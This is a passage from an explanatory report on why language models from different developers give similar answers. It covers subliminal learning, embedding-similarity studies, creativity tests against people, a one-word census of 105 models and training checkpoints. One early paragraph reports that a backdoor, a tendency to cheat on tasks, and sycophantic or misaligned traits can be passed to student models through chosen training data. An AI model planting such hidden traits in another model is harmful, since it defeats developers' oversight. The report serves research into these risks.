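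Later experiments support the idea that much of the signal is specific to one model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues represented a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity and tested whether pushing a model in that direction helped it predict text written by a model with the trait. The push helped most reliably when the direction and the text came from the same model.

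Tang and colleagues found, however, that a preference can pass between models without a shared starting point. They gave small base models a preference for an animal, trained student models on numbers these models wrote, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students were more likely than every control to name the animal. Among those students, the median gain over a matched control was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures and training data, 14% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 2.5 points. The strongest transfers between different models often required so much training that the student got worse at writing in general.

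Transfer was more dependable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, occurring in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This matters for distillation when a developer has access to those probabilities. It does not apply to AI text on the web, which contains only the words the model chose.

Ordinary prose can carry traits between model families more easily than numbers can. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, normal-looking answers to open-ended questions passed on a favourable attitude to subjects such as Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. Prose can convey an attitude through tone and choice of detail, so a filter that removes direct mentions may leave other clues in the text. If so, the trait is not hidden in the same way as a love of owls in a list of numbers.

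Carefully selecting data can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing, from an existing set of ranked answers, the examples that best matched the preferences of a model instructed to be sycophantic or misaligned. Training on them strengthened the chosen trait in every student model tested. However, these examples were chosen deliberately to have this effect, and web pages would not be selected that way by accident.

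More complicated traits can also pass from one model to another. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of an improved ability to count letters, a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) and a tendency to cheat on tasks, although success depended heavily on the exact set-up.

Hidden transmission is unlikely to explain much of the similarity between rival models built on different base models. As far as anyone has disclosed, GPT, Claude and Qwen do not share a starting point, and the web text each trains on mixes the others' output with a lot of human writing. They are more likely to pick up habits that are visible in the text. The risk of hidden transmission is greater when developers build on the same open base model. If one company fine-tunes a Qwen model and publishes its output, another company that trains the same Qwen model on that output could give it traits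 that neither company would find by reading the text.

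## Similar answers to open-ended questions

The experiments in the previous section deliberately trained small models on AI text. Outside researchers can't change how commercial models are trained, so they put the same questions to many of them and compare the answers. Questions with many good answers are the most useful, since two models that both name Paris as the capital of France may agree only because that is correct.

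### A hundred prompts and more than 70 models

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues took prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept about 26,000 that invite many different answers and selected 100 for their main test. One prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and another for two or three sentences to sell a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. To check that the prompts were open-ended, they showed a sample of 100 prompts to three people each. For 89 of these, most of the three agreed that several different answers would be equally valid.

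More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times, and the paper gives detailed results for 25 of them. The answers could vary because each model picked its next word at random according to its own probabilities, excluding only the least likely words, which together made up the last 10% of the probability. Even so, in 79% of cases a model's 50 answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8.

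Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Some answers shared exact phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used to advertise the phone cases. Prompts that allow more answers produced only slightly more variety. Average similarity was 0.800 for prompts that at least one judge thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

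For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers from the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. On average, those 50 answers came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from a single model.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who re-analysed the study in September 2026, worked out the opposite extreme, complete mixing. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 answers would be like a random draw from the pool. Each model would have about a one-in-eight chance of being absent, so about 22 of the 25 would appear. The observed figure of eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. It is hard to conclude more, because nobody has run the same test on 25 people.

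### The metaphors about time

In the study's best-known result, Jiang and colleagues plotted the metaphors for time in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also obtained 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models with downloadable weights. They then used a language model, Claude Fable 5, to record what each answer compared time to.

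| Time compared to | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The percentages for the new answers add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In both sets the river dominates, and weaving is one of many minor alternatives. The two-dimensional plot was a poor guide because, in the new data, such plots captured only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings. Three methods of finding clusters in the full embeddings of the original answers gave between 4 and 44 clusters, and only deliberately coarse settings gave fewer. Jiang and colleagues concede that their contrast between rivers and weavers may be an oversimplification, and that embeddings may miss some of the variety in creative answers.

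Losing the second cluster does not make the models more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety by an effective number of metaphors, calculated from the share pᵢ that each metaphor has:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 across all the new answers, but much of this variety came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Five of the models wrote most of those 132 answers. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number was 1.86, less than the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

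However, time is an extreme example. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other subjects, including love, travel and food, and found that individual models repeated themselves most on time. The near-unanimity about rivers therefore overstates how alike models are on open-ended questions in general.

### A stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline, but almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more alike than those, even if two strangers wrote them. The stricter baseline mentioned earlier avoids this problem by using pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. This is somewhat circular because the same embeddings also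 supplied the similarity scores. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 labeled the core idea of each of 100 answers from the text alone.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled from the text | 54% | 20% |

A score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers express the same idea, because between a fifth and a third of the different-idea pairs also score that high. But the original pairs do so 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so the prompt does not explain all of the similarity.

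It is less clear how much of this excess concerns rival models. The original study's 61% comes from a test in which one model wrote both answers in a pair, so the excess is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves. That test used a sampling method meant to increase variety, but ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high. For different models, the closest comparison is between the original study's averages of 0.71 to 0.82 and the different-idea medians of 0.70 and 0.72. The least similar models were about level with those medians, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were about 0.1 above them.

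People would probably exceed this baseline too, because some pairs of people have the same idea and the baseline excludes all such pairs by design. Scoring above it shows that models sometimes produce the same idea, but not that they do so more often than people.

### Comparison with people

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, supply the human comparison that the *Artificial Hivemind* study lacks, though on different tasks. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people, recruited online, and 22 models:

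- The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a book or a fork.
- Forward Flow gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each one the next that comes to mind.
- The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

Individually, the models did about as well as people. They scored slightly higher for originality on the alternative uses task (0.711, against 0.696 for people) and on the unrelated nouns task, and slightly lower on the word chain task. A user who sees only one model's answers would therefore have little reason to think them unoriginal.

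Wenger and Kenett found the differences when they compared each participant's answers with everyone else's. They used only seven models for this, each from a different developer, so that models from one family would not inflate the similarity. The table shows the average embedding distance, where a lower number means more similar answers.

| Test | Between models | Between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
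| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large, so these differences are very large.

Some of the gap on alternative uses came from the form of the answers. Models tended to write longer phrases than people, and any shared phrasing would make their answers look more alike. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers, the distances were 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, and the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still large.

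The human answers may include some from chatbots, the problem that led Schaeffer and colleagues to abandon their pilot. Wenger and Kenett screened out bots and compared their participants with people in earlier studies, finding that their participants' answers varied more on two tests and less on the alternative uses test. If some participants used chatbots, they probably made people look more alike than they are, which would mean the true gap between people and models is larger.

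Asking for more creativity helped a little. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as original and bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score, which raised the distance on alternative uses from 0.459 to 0.576. But telling them to be bland and soulless also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come simply from changing the instructions. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers also made the models choose words more randomly, and that the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish.

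Schaeffer and colleagues had somewhat more success with metaphors. Their most effective rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The models can evidently give other answers when the prompt is reworded, so much of their similarity is in their default answers.

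Wenger and Kenett's results are hard to explain by shared human text alone. If two models each reproduced the full range of human answers, their answers should differ about as much as two people's. Shared human text could explain which answers are most popular, but some other influence probably makes the models choose them more often than people do.

### Similar content in different words

All these results rely heavily on embeddings, which capture only part of what makes two texts alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well embedding scores match human judgement in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a further reply to the *Artificial Hivemind* study. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings for each pair. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement. A method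 that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with ratings of similarity in form. One pair scored 0.852 on embeddings, but people rated its similarity only three out of five for meaning and one out of five for form.

The team then compared 18 models on 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and tone. To put the measures on one scale, they used three average distances: between two answers by the same model to the same prompt (D_intra), between answers by different models to the same prompt (D_inter), and between answers picked at random from all prompts and models (D_random).

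N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 when a rival's answer is as close to a model's answer as the model's own second attempt, and 0 when it is no closer than a random answer. For embeddings, the distance was 0.101 between answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.895 for random answers, so N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905.

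| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Length of answer | 0.433 |
| Shared sequences of words (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Stock openings | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.101 |

The embedding score is the highest of all 25 measures. Models share much of their content and general tone, but each has its own wording and its own way of beginning and ending an answer. The identical phrases in the phone-case advertisements are therefore real but not typical. N is less reliable for habits that hardly depend on the prompt, such as closing phrases, because the random pairs include answers by the same model. Qiu and colleagues therefore use N to rank the measures, not to calculate exactly how alike the models are.

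### Whether models are becoming more alike

If exposure to AI text is making models alike, they should have become more similar as that text spread. Patel and colleagues, including Wenger, looked for this trend in 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts from the *Artificial Hivemind* study once and suggested alternative uses for ten objects. The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, compared only models from different developers.

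On alternative uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 prompts, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and mostly from 2025 onwards. To check that the result didn't depend on families with many models, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each group. The trend was downward every time, on both sets of prompts.

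Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distance fell by 10% between 2024 and 2026 in a smaller comparison of 15 models from five families. But of the 21 measures of distance between models that changed significantly, 14 rose. Distance in sentence-by-sentence content grew by 9.6%, and distance in closing phrases by 169%. Layout was the main exception, as the models became more alike in their use of lists and the density of their paragraphs. Over the same period, individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

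Together, these results suggest that models from different developers increasingly write about the same themes, though their details and wording are less alike. This doesn't quite fit the idea that the models absorb each other's prose from web pages, since wording should then spread along with themes. But people who post a chatbot's answer online often cut its opening and closing remarks, so stock phrases may be the part of its style that reaches the web least.

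### Clues to the cause

None of these studies tested a cause. Jiang and colleagues write that the exact causes are unclear because developers keep their training details secret. They suggest contamination from synthetic data, which would cover both distillation and exposure through the web. Wenger's hunch, quoted in Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, was that commercial models are alike because they have all trained on the whole internet and have the same goal. Her research group, Argus Lab, also raises the concern on its page *AI and creativity* (2024) that developers will scrape other models' output into their training data.

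It is unclear why particular models resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended to be unusually similar to models from other families, which would fit the idea that other developers' models have learned from ChatGPT's output, through either the web or distillation. However, the Qwen models in Alibaba's paid service had the same tendency, and they are unlikely to have written most of the AI text on the English-language web. A model that usually gives the most common answer will also be similar to many others, even if none of them learned from it.

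The seven models Wenger and Kenett tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, came out in 2024. Most of their web training text must date from when AI wrote at most a few percent of pages, yet their answers were already much more alike than people's. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the earliest group, which begins with models from March 2023, had an average distance of about 0.50 between models on the alternative uses test. Wenger and Kenett measured 0.738 between people on the same test with the same embedding model. The studies used different objects and instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that roughly two-thirds of today's gap between models and people existed before AI text was common online.

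AI text on the web is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the models gave similar answers on this test, although it could have contributed to the increase in similarity since 2023. Distillation is harder to rule out for the early models, because developers could train on a rival's answers as soon as ChatGPT was available.

Similar post-training could also have produced the increase. When Qiu and colleagues followed two open training pipelines, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, the embedding distance between the models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.164 at the end of reinforcement learning. The models became more alike without any further pretraining on web pages. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so competing companies' models might not become more alike in the same way.

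## One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh avoided the difficulties of embedding scores by asking for one word at a time, so that two answers either match or don't. In the October 2026 version of the census, 105 models answered 96 prompts. One prompt was "Pick a word", and the others asked for an example from a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The categories included cheeses, clouds, philosophers, virtues and car brands.

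### How the census scores a model

Each model received each prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation with no other instructions. Parikh collected the answers between July and early October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. A program then merged plurals with their singulars and combined variants such as "T-rex" and "tyrannosaurus", which left 78,348 valid answers.

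The one-word instruction could itself have made the models agree, so Parikh also asked the questions without it and took the first answer in each reply. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, compared with 94% in the one-word version. People's names were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter in the one-word answers, but van Gogh led when models could write more, perhaps because his usual name takes more than one word. The ranking of individual models also changed a lot, so the census is more reliable for the group than for any one model.

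The main score, answer-choice surprisal, measures how unusual an answer is among the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂ [(times other models gave this answer + 1) / (all answers from other models + number of distinct answers)]

The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have an infinite score.

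Take "Pick a word", which drew 816 answers and 122 distinct words. "Serendipity" appeared 372 times and "apple" 44 times. Suppose one model said "serendipity" in all eight runs. Without its own answers, 808 remain, of which 364 are "serendipity":

−log₂ [(364 + 1) / (808 + 122)] = −log₂ 0.392 = 1.35 bits

If it had said "apple" eight times instead, the other models would have said "apple" 36 times:

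−log₂ [(36 + 1) / (808 + 122)] = −log₂ 0.0398 = 4.65 bits

The difference of 3.3 bits means that "apple" is about a tenth as common as "serendipity". A word that no other model chose would score 9.86 bits.

A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. The most conformist, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 1.00, and the least conformist, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 5.30. A model can get a high score by consistently giving an unusual answer, as Claude Fable 5 did when it answered gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese. It can also get one by varying its answers. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04, but only 0.94 when Parikh asked for its most probable answer each time, so its first choices were among the most ordinary.

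### How far the models agree

Oak made up 95% of the 105 models' answers for trees. Hammer also made up 95% for tools, rose 92% for flowers and the Sahara 99% for deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. The models agreed much less where no example is obvious. The most common virtue, honesty, made up only 23% of answers, and the most common country 31%.

Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly agreed on a second choice. Edison was the most common answer for an inventor, and 95% of the other answers were Tesla. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Answers also clustered when Parikh asked the 44 models in an earlier version of the census for an unusual fruit, with durian and rambutan making up 78% of them.

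The 87 models from major American and Chinese developers and from companies that sell to businesses gave the most common answer 64% of the time on average. The other 18, mostly small open models and models tuned to play characters, gave it 56% of the time, so small or eccentric models did not cause the agreement. The two groups still had the same most common answer in 82 of the 96 categories.

### Comparison with people

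Psychologists have long asked people to name members of a category. Parikh compared the models with a collection of their answers that Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004. The collection covers 20 of the census categories and gives the share of people who named each answer first.

On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people, for instance, named oak as their first tree. Some common human answers were almost absent from the models' answers. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

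Each person answered once and each model eight times, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with a full record of human answers. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers, the measure of variety that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Although 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had also given, the two groups' top answers matched in only 5 of the 14 categories, fewer than one would expect if models simply reproduced people's favourites.

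Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, note that the American participants typed as many answers as they could in 30 seconds. The models had to give just one. If people could give only one answer, they might choose a more obvious one, which would narrow the gap. But in their own British data, Banks and Connell found that people already tended to name typical examples first.

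Small changes in wording can also change the answers considerably. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers when Parikh asked for "a gemstone", but 88% when the prompt used the psychologists' wording, "a precious stone". For the six categories where the wording differed, Parikh therefore used the psychologists' version and put it to the 44 models from the earlier census. In the other categories, all the models saw one fixed wording, so they might agree less if the phrasing varied, as it does among real users.

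The human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004, and such answers vary with place and time. Banks and Connell found British and American answers similar for colours but very different for trees. The most common dances in an American collection from 1969 were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot; in 2004 they were ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop. Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 1,011 Australians aged 18 to 85 for *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*. The blue tit, the second most common bird in the British data, did not appear in the Australian list.

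A more varied group of people would probably give more varied answers than American students, so on this point the census may understate the gap. The students' shared surroundings clearly affected their choice of country. 66% named the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers.

The 20 categories are not a typical sample of the census either. The models' most common answer had an average share of 69% in these categories, compared with 63% across all the prompts. These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but none seems large enough to explain the difference between 75% and 34%.

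### Whether models repeat the commonest word

Models don't seem to simply choose the word that appears most often in their training text. Parikh listed every answer that any model gave in a category and looked up how common each word is in ordinary writing. The modal answer was the most common of these words in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot", yet carrot took 92% of the answers for vegetables and potato took 4 answers out of 828. "Serendipity" was the 113th most common of the 122 words that models picked.

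Within a category, more common words tended to get more answers, with an average correlation of 0.30. But if models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the top answer in each category would have averaged a 12% share, but it averaged 63%. The test somewhat favoured the frequency explanation because it counted every meaning of a word. The count for "rose", for example, included its use as the past tense of "rise".

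However, word frequency is a crude measure of what a model learns about a category. People mention potatoes in recipes and shopping lists without giving them as an example of a vegetable. A better test would count how often each word appears as an example of its category, in texts such as dictionaries and school exercises. The result therefore rules out the explanation that models simply repeat the words people write most often, but not every explanation based on shared human text.

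It does not rule out exposure to AI text either. The counts come from the 2022 version of wordfreq, which its maker built from large amounts of text in many languages, according to *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. That version is too old to reflect the spread of chatbot prose, so a word such as "serendipity" could be rare in it but much more common in the text that recent models learned from.

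### Family resemblance

If training on the same web text were making model families more alike, answers peculiar to one family should become harder to find. Common answers such as "oak" don't help identify these, because models from every family give them. Parikh therefore excluded the most common answer and gave rarer matches more weight.

Two models are more likely to match on such answers by chance if both often avoid the most popular answer, or if both usually give the second or third most popular. To account for these habits, Parikh created random versions of the data by redrawing each answer from within its popularity band (first, second to third, or lower).

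Models from the same family still shared more rare answers than they did in the random versions. The difference in weighted matches between relatives and non-relatives was 6.01, compared with 2.66 in the random versions. Of the 93 models with a relative in the census, 56 had a relative as their nearest neighbour, compared with about 43 expected by chance. The chance figure is high because relatives tend to be similar in how often they give common answers. Only the excess of about 13 reflects a shared tendency to choose particular words.

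Parikh found the resemblance only when pooling whole families of models. No single pair among the 5,460 stood out after the same adjustments, probably because two models have few chances to share a rare answer across only 96 prompts.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found similar family traces with different questions. He asked 165 models for things such as a random number, a colour or a city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and compared how often each model gave each answer. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Bruckner's chance figure accounts only for family size, not for shared habits, so his margin isn't directly comparable with Parikh's, which looks much narrower.

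Rival models clearly differed on some of Bruckner's questions. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Models that give the same answer to one question, such as "oak", can still have different defaults on others.

Signs of a model's family can also disappear. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy post-training. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers differed from a Qwen model's no more than two samples from a single model usually differ. Bruckner presents this as a statistical match that may have an innocent explanation, not as an accusation. If one company's product does turn out to be another's model, some of the apparent agreement between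 rivals comes from counting the same model twice.

### Changes from release to release

Parikh followed six model families through successive releases. The table gives the surprisal, in bits, of an early and a recent model from each family. Lower surprisal means more conformist answers.

| Family | Early model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 1.20 |
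| Grok | Grok 4.20: 1.82 | Grok 4.7: 1.20 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5 72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3.8 2.4T: 1.20 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3-0324: 1.61 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 1.81 |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist. Claude did too at first, and Opus 4.5 had the lowest score in the census. Several fifth-generation Claude models then moved away from the common answers, with Fable 5 at 1.76, Opus 5 at 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Others, including Sonnet 5 at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35, stayed fairly close to them. DeepSeek's scores went up and down.

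Across the six families, later releases had slightly lower surprisal, with a correlation of −0.27. But developers sell models in tiers, from small, fast models to large flagships, and the mix of tiers changes over time. The Gemini row, for example, compares a large Pro model with a cheaper Flash model. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

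The decline in GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen remained after this check. Excluding Claude restored a clear overall decline, at −0.40, but Parikh decided to exclude it only after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

Patel and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer answers from different developers' models grew more alike between 2023 and 2026. The two results may not conflict, because models could converge on themes without converging on single words. Model size may also explain part of the difference, because they did not separate small models from large ones and list this as a check still to do.

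### Two models from one base

DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 show how much a developer can change a model without pretraining a new one. According to Parikh's reading of the company's release notes, V3-0324 is the original V3 base model with new post-training. V3.2 comes from the same base, with further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe.

V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, close to the middle of the census, while V3.2 scored 3.23 and was the third least conformist of the 105 models. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and V3.2 in only 7. When asked for a language, V3.2 sometimes chose Esperanto or Swahili.

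Much of the gap comes from this scatter. When Parikh asked both models for their most probable answers, the scores were 2.03 and 1.48, so the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. In an earlier test on some of the categories, Parikh ran both models through the same hosting company and found the same contrast, which makes a technical fault unlikely.

DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on reasoning generated by R1, another of its models. Training on model output is one plausible cause of V3-0324's narrow range of answers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because V3.2 was also built on models trained on such output.

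### Whether exposure through the web fits the pattern

If the AI text spreading across the web were the main influence on one-word answers, later models in every family and tier should be more conformist.

Four families fit that prediction, but Claude's fifth generation and DeepSeek V3.2 moved the other way while AI text was spreading faster than ever. Any new web text in V3.2's further training should also have pulled it towards the common answers. Exposure to AI text may still have made these models more conformist, with later training more than reversing the effect. The census tests only finished assistants, so it can't separate the two effects, but Parikh's additional tests on open models also suggest that post-training matters most.

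Much of the agreement also seems to predate the AI text. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to the generation of models behind the original ChatGPT, so its pretraining text can't have contained much chatbot prose. It still gave the census's most common answer 60% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Another possible explanation for the 60% is that later models learned their answers from ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI's early models should be near the centre of the group, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was the 16th least conformist model and GPT-4o the 43rd. This is only a rough check, because GPT-3.5's score is partly due to scatter and a great deal of online text also comes from later OpenAI models.

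Some of the decline in surprisal may come from reasoning rather than training text. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Parikh switched this off in 25 models that allow it, and their average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. Of the 25, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning at its usual setting than with it off. The average difference of 0.56 bits is about two-thirds of the GPT family's fall from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6.1 Sol, and it arose without any change to the models' training.

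## Where in training the shared answers appear

Researchers can't tell from a finished assistant alone whether it picked up a favourite answer in pretraining or in later training. A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage. Researchers can compare these to see whether the model already favoured answers such as "oak" and "river" after pretraining or began to later.

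### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh ran the 96 census prompts 20 times each on checkpoints of several open models and scored the answers against those of the 105 census models. The table gives the average surprisal in bits, where lower means more conformist. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
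|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

All three models moved furthest towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the census favourite rose from 23% to 54% at that stage. Part of this rise comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

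To separate what the models prefer from how well they follow instructions, Parikh also checked which of the six or so most popular census answers in each category each model rated most likely. The base models put the census favourite first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT strengthened the preference, raising the favourite's share of the candidates' combined probability from 44% to 58%. This test is easier than a free choice because the model only had to rank oak, for example, above a few other popular trees.

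"Serendipity" followed a different pattern. Parikh asked each OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoint 200 times to pick a word. The base model never gave "serendipity", but after SFT the word was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

The word "serendipity" occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these show a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the one it returns most often. A language model wrote this material, so OLMo may have picked up the habit from another model's output through its SFT data rather than from the web. The evidence is only a correlation, and the two smaller models never gave the word at any stage. The finished OLMo model also says it far less often than the census models, so this possible source can't explain why the habit is stronger in those models.

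### Teaching a model to write metaphors

Fortier and colleagues looked at longer answers. They sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 prompts in the *Artificial Hivemind* study from checkpoints of two OLMo 3 and two Tülu 3 models. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was already 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT and reached 0.81 to 0.84 by the end of training. Nearly all the prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT also had the most uniform answers later.

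They conclude that most of the convergence is in place after SFT. This fits OLMo 3 better than Tülu 3. After SFT, the two Tülu models scored 0.71 and 0.73, about the same as Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers that express different ideas. DPO raised the scores to 0.80 and 0.82, so most of the increase above that baseline came from DPO.

SFT could have taught the models these answers or brought out tendencies they already had. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction set with no metaphors. They added 30 metaphors to teach the format "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five test subjects (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image that might steer the answers.

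The trained model still used some images clearly more often than others. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, while its answers for hope varied more. Across the five subjects, the most common image made up 39% of the answers on average. A less common format, "Like Y, X is", produced similar images, but the answers agreed less often.

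Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each subject and retrained the model from scratch. They repeated this with metaphors that varied in popularity.

| Image in the added example | How often the model then used it |
|---|---|
| The existing favourite | 48–92% |
| The sixth most common | 1–12% |
| A food | 0% |

The food examples compared time to a sandwich and doubt to a piece of sushi left out too long. After training on the sandwich example, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It began comparing time to a sandwich only when the training set contained five to seven copies of the example.

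Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can strengthen a preference but not introduce one. Their test with repeated copies shows that this holds only when few training examples express the preference. Five copies make up about 0.5% of that test's small training set. The same share of OLMo's 2.15 million examples would be about 11,000, and a developer who trains on a rival's answers could well include that many answers that share a habit. The comparison is rough, because what a model learns also depends on its size and on how often it sees each example.

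By the same rough measure, "serendipity" was much rarer in OLMo's SFT data than a single food metaphor was in the Llama experiment, yet OLMo still picked it up. The OLMo base model may therefore already have had a tendency to produce the word that Parikh's prompt didn't reveal.

A weakness of the metaphor experiments is that the researchers wrote the added examples with Claude. The 30 format examples contained none of the favourite images, but their tone could still have nudged the model towards chatbot-like metaphors.

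### Base models that start like assistants

Tests on base models, which have had no further training, avoid this problem. Fortier and colleagues tried three ways of getting metaphors from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. The plainest prompt was an unfinished sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the models completed with varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. The answers were more uniform when three well-known metaphors came before the unfinished one, and most uniform when the plain prompt started with "Sure! Happy to help."

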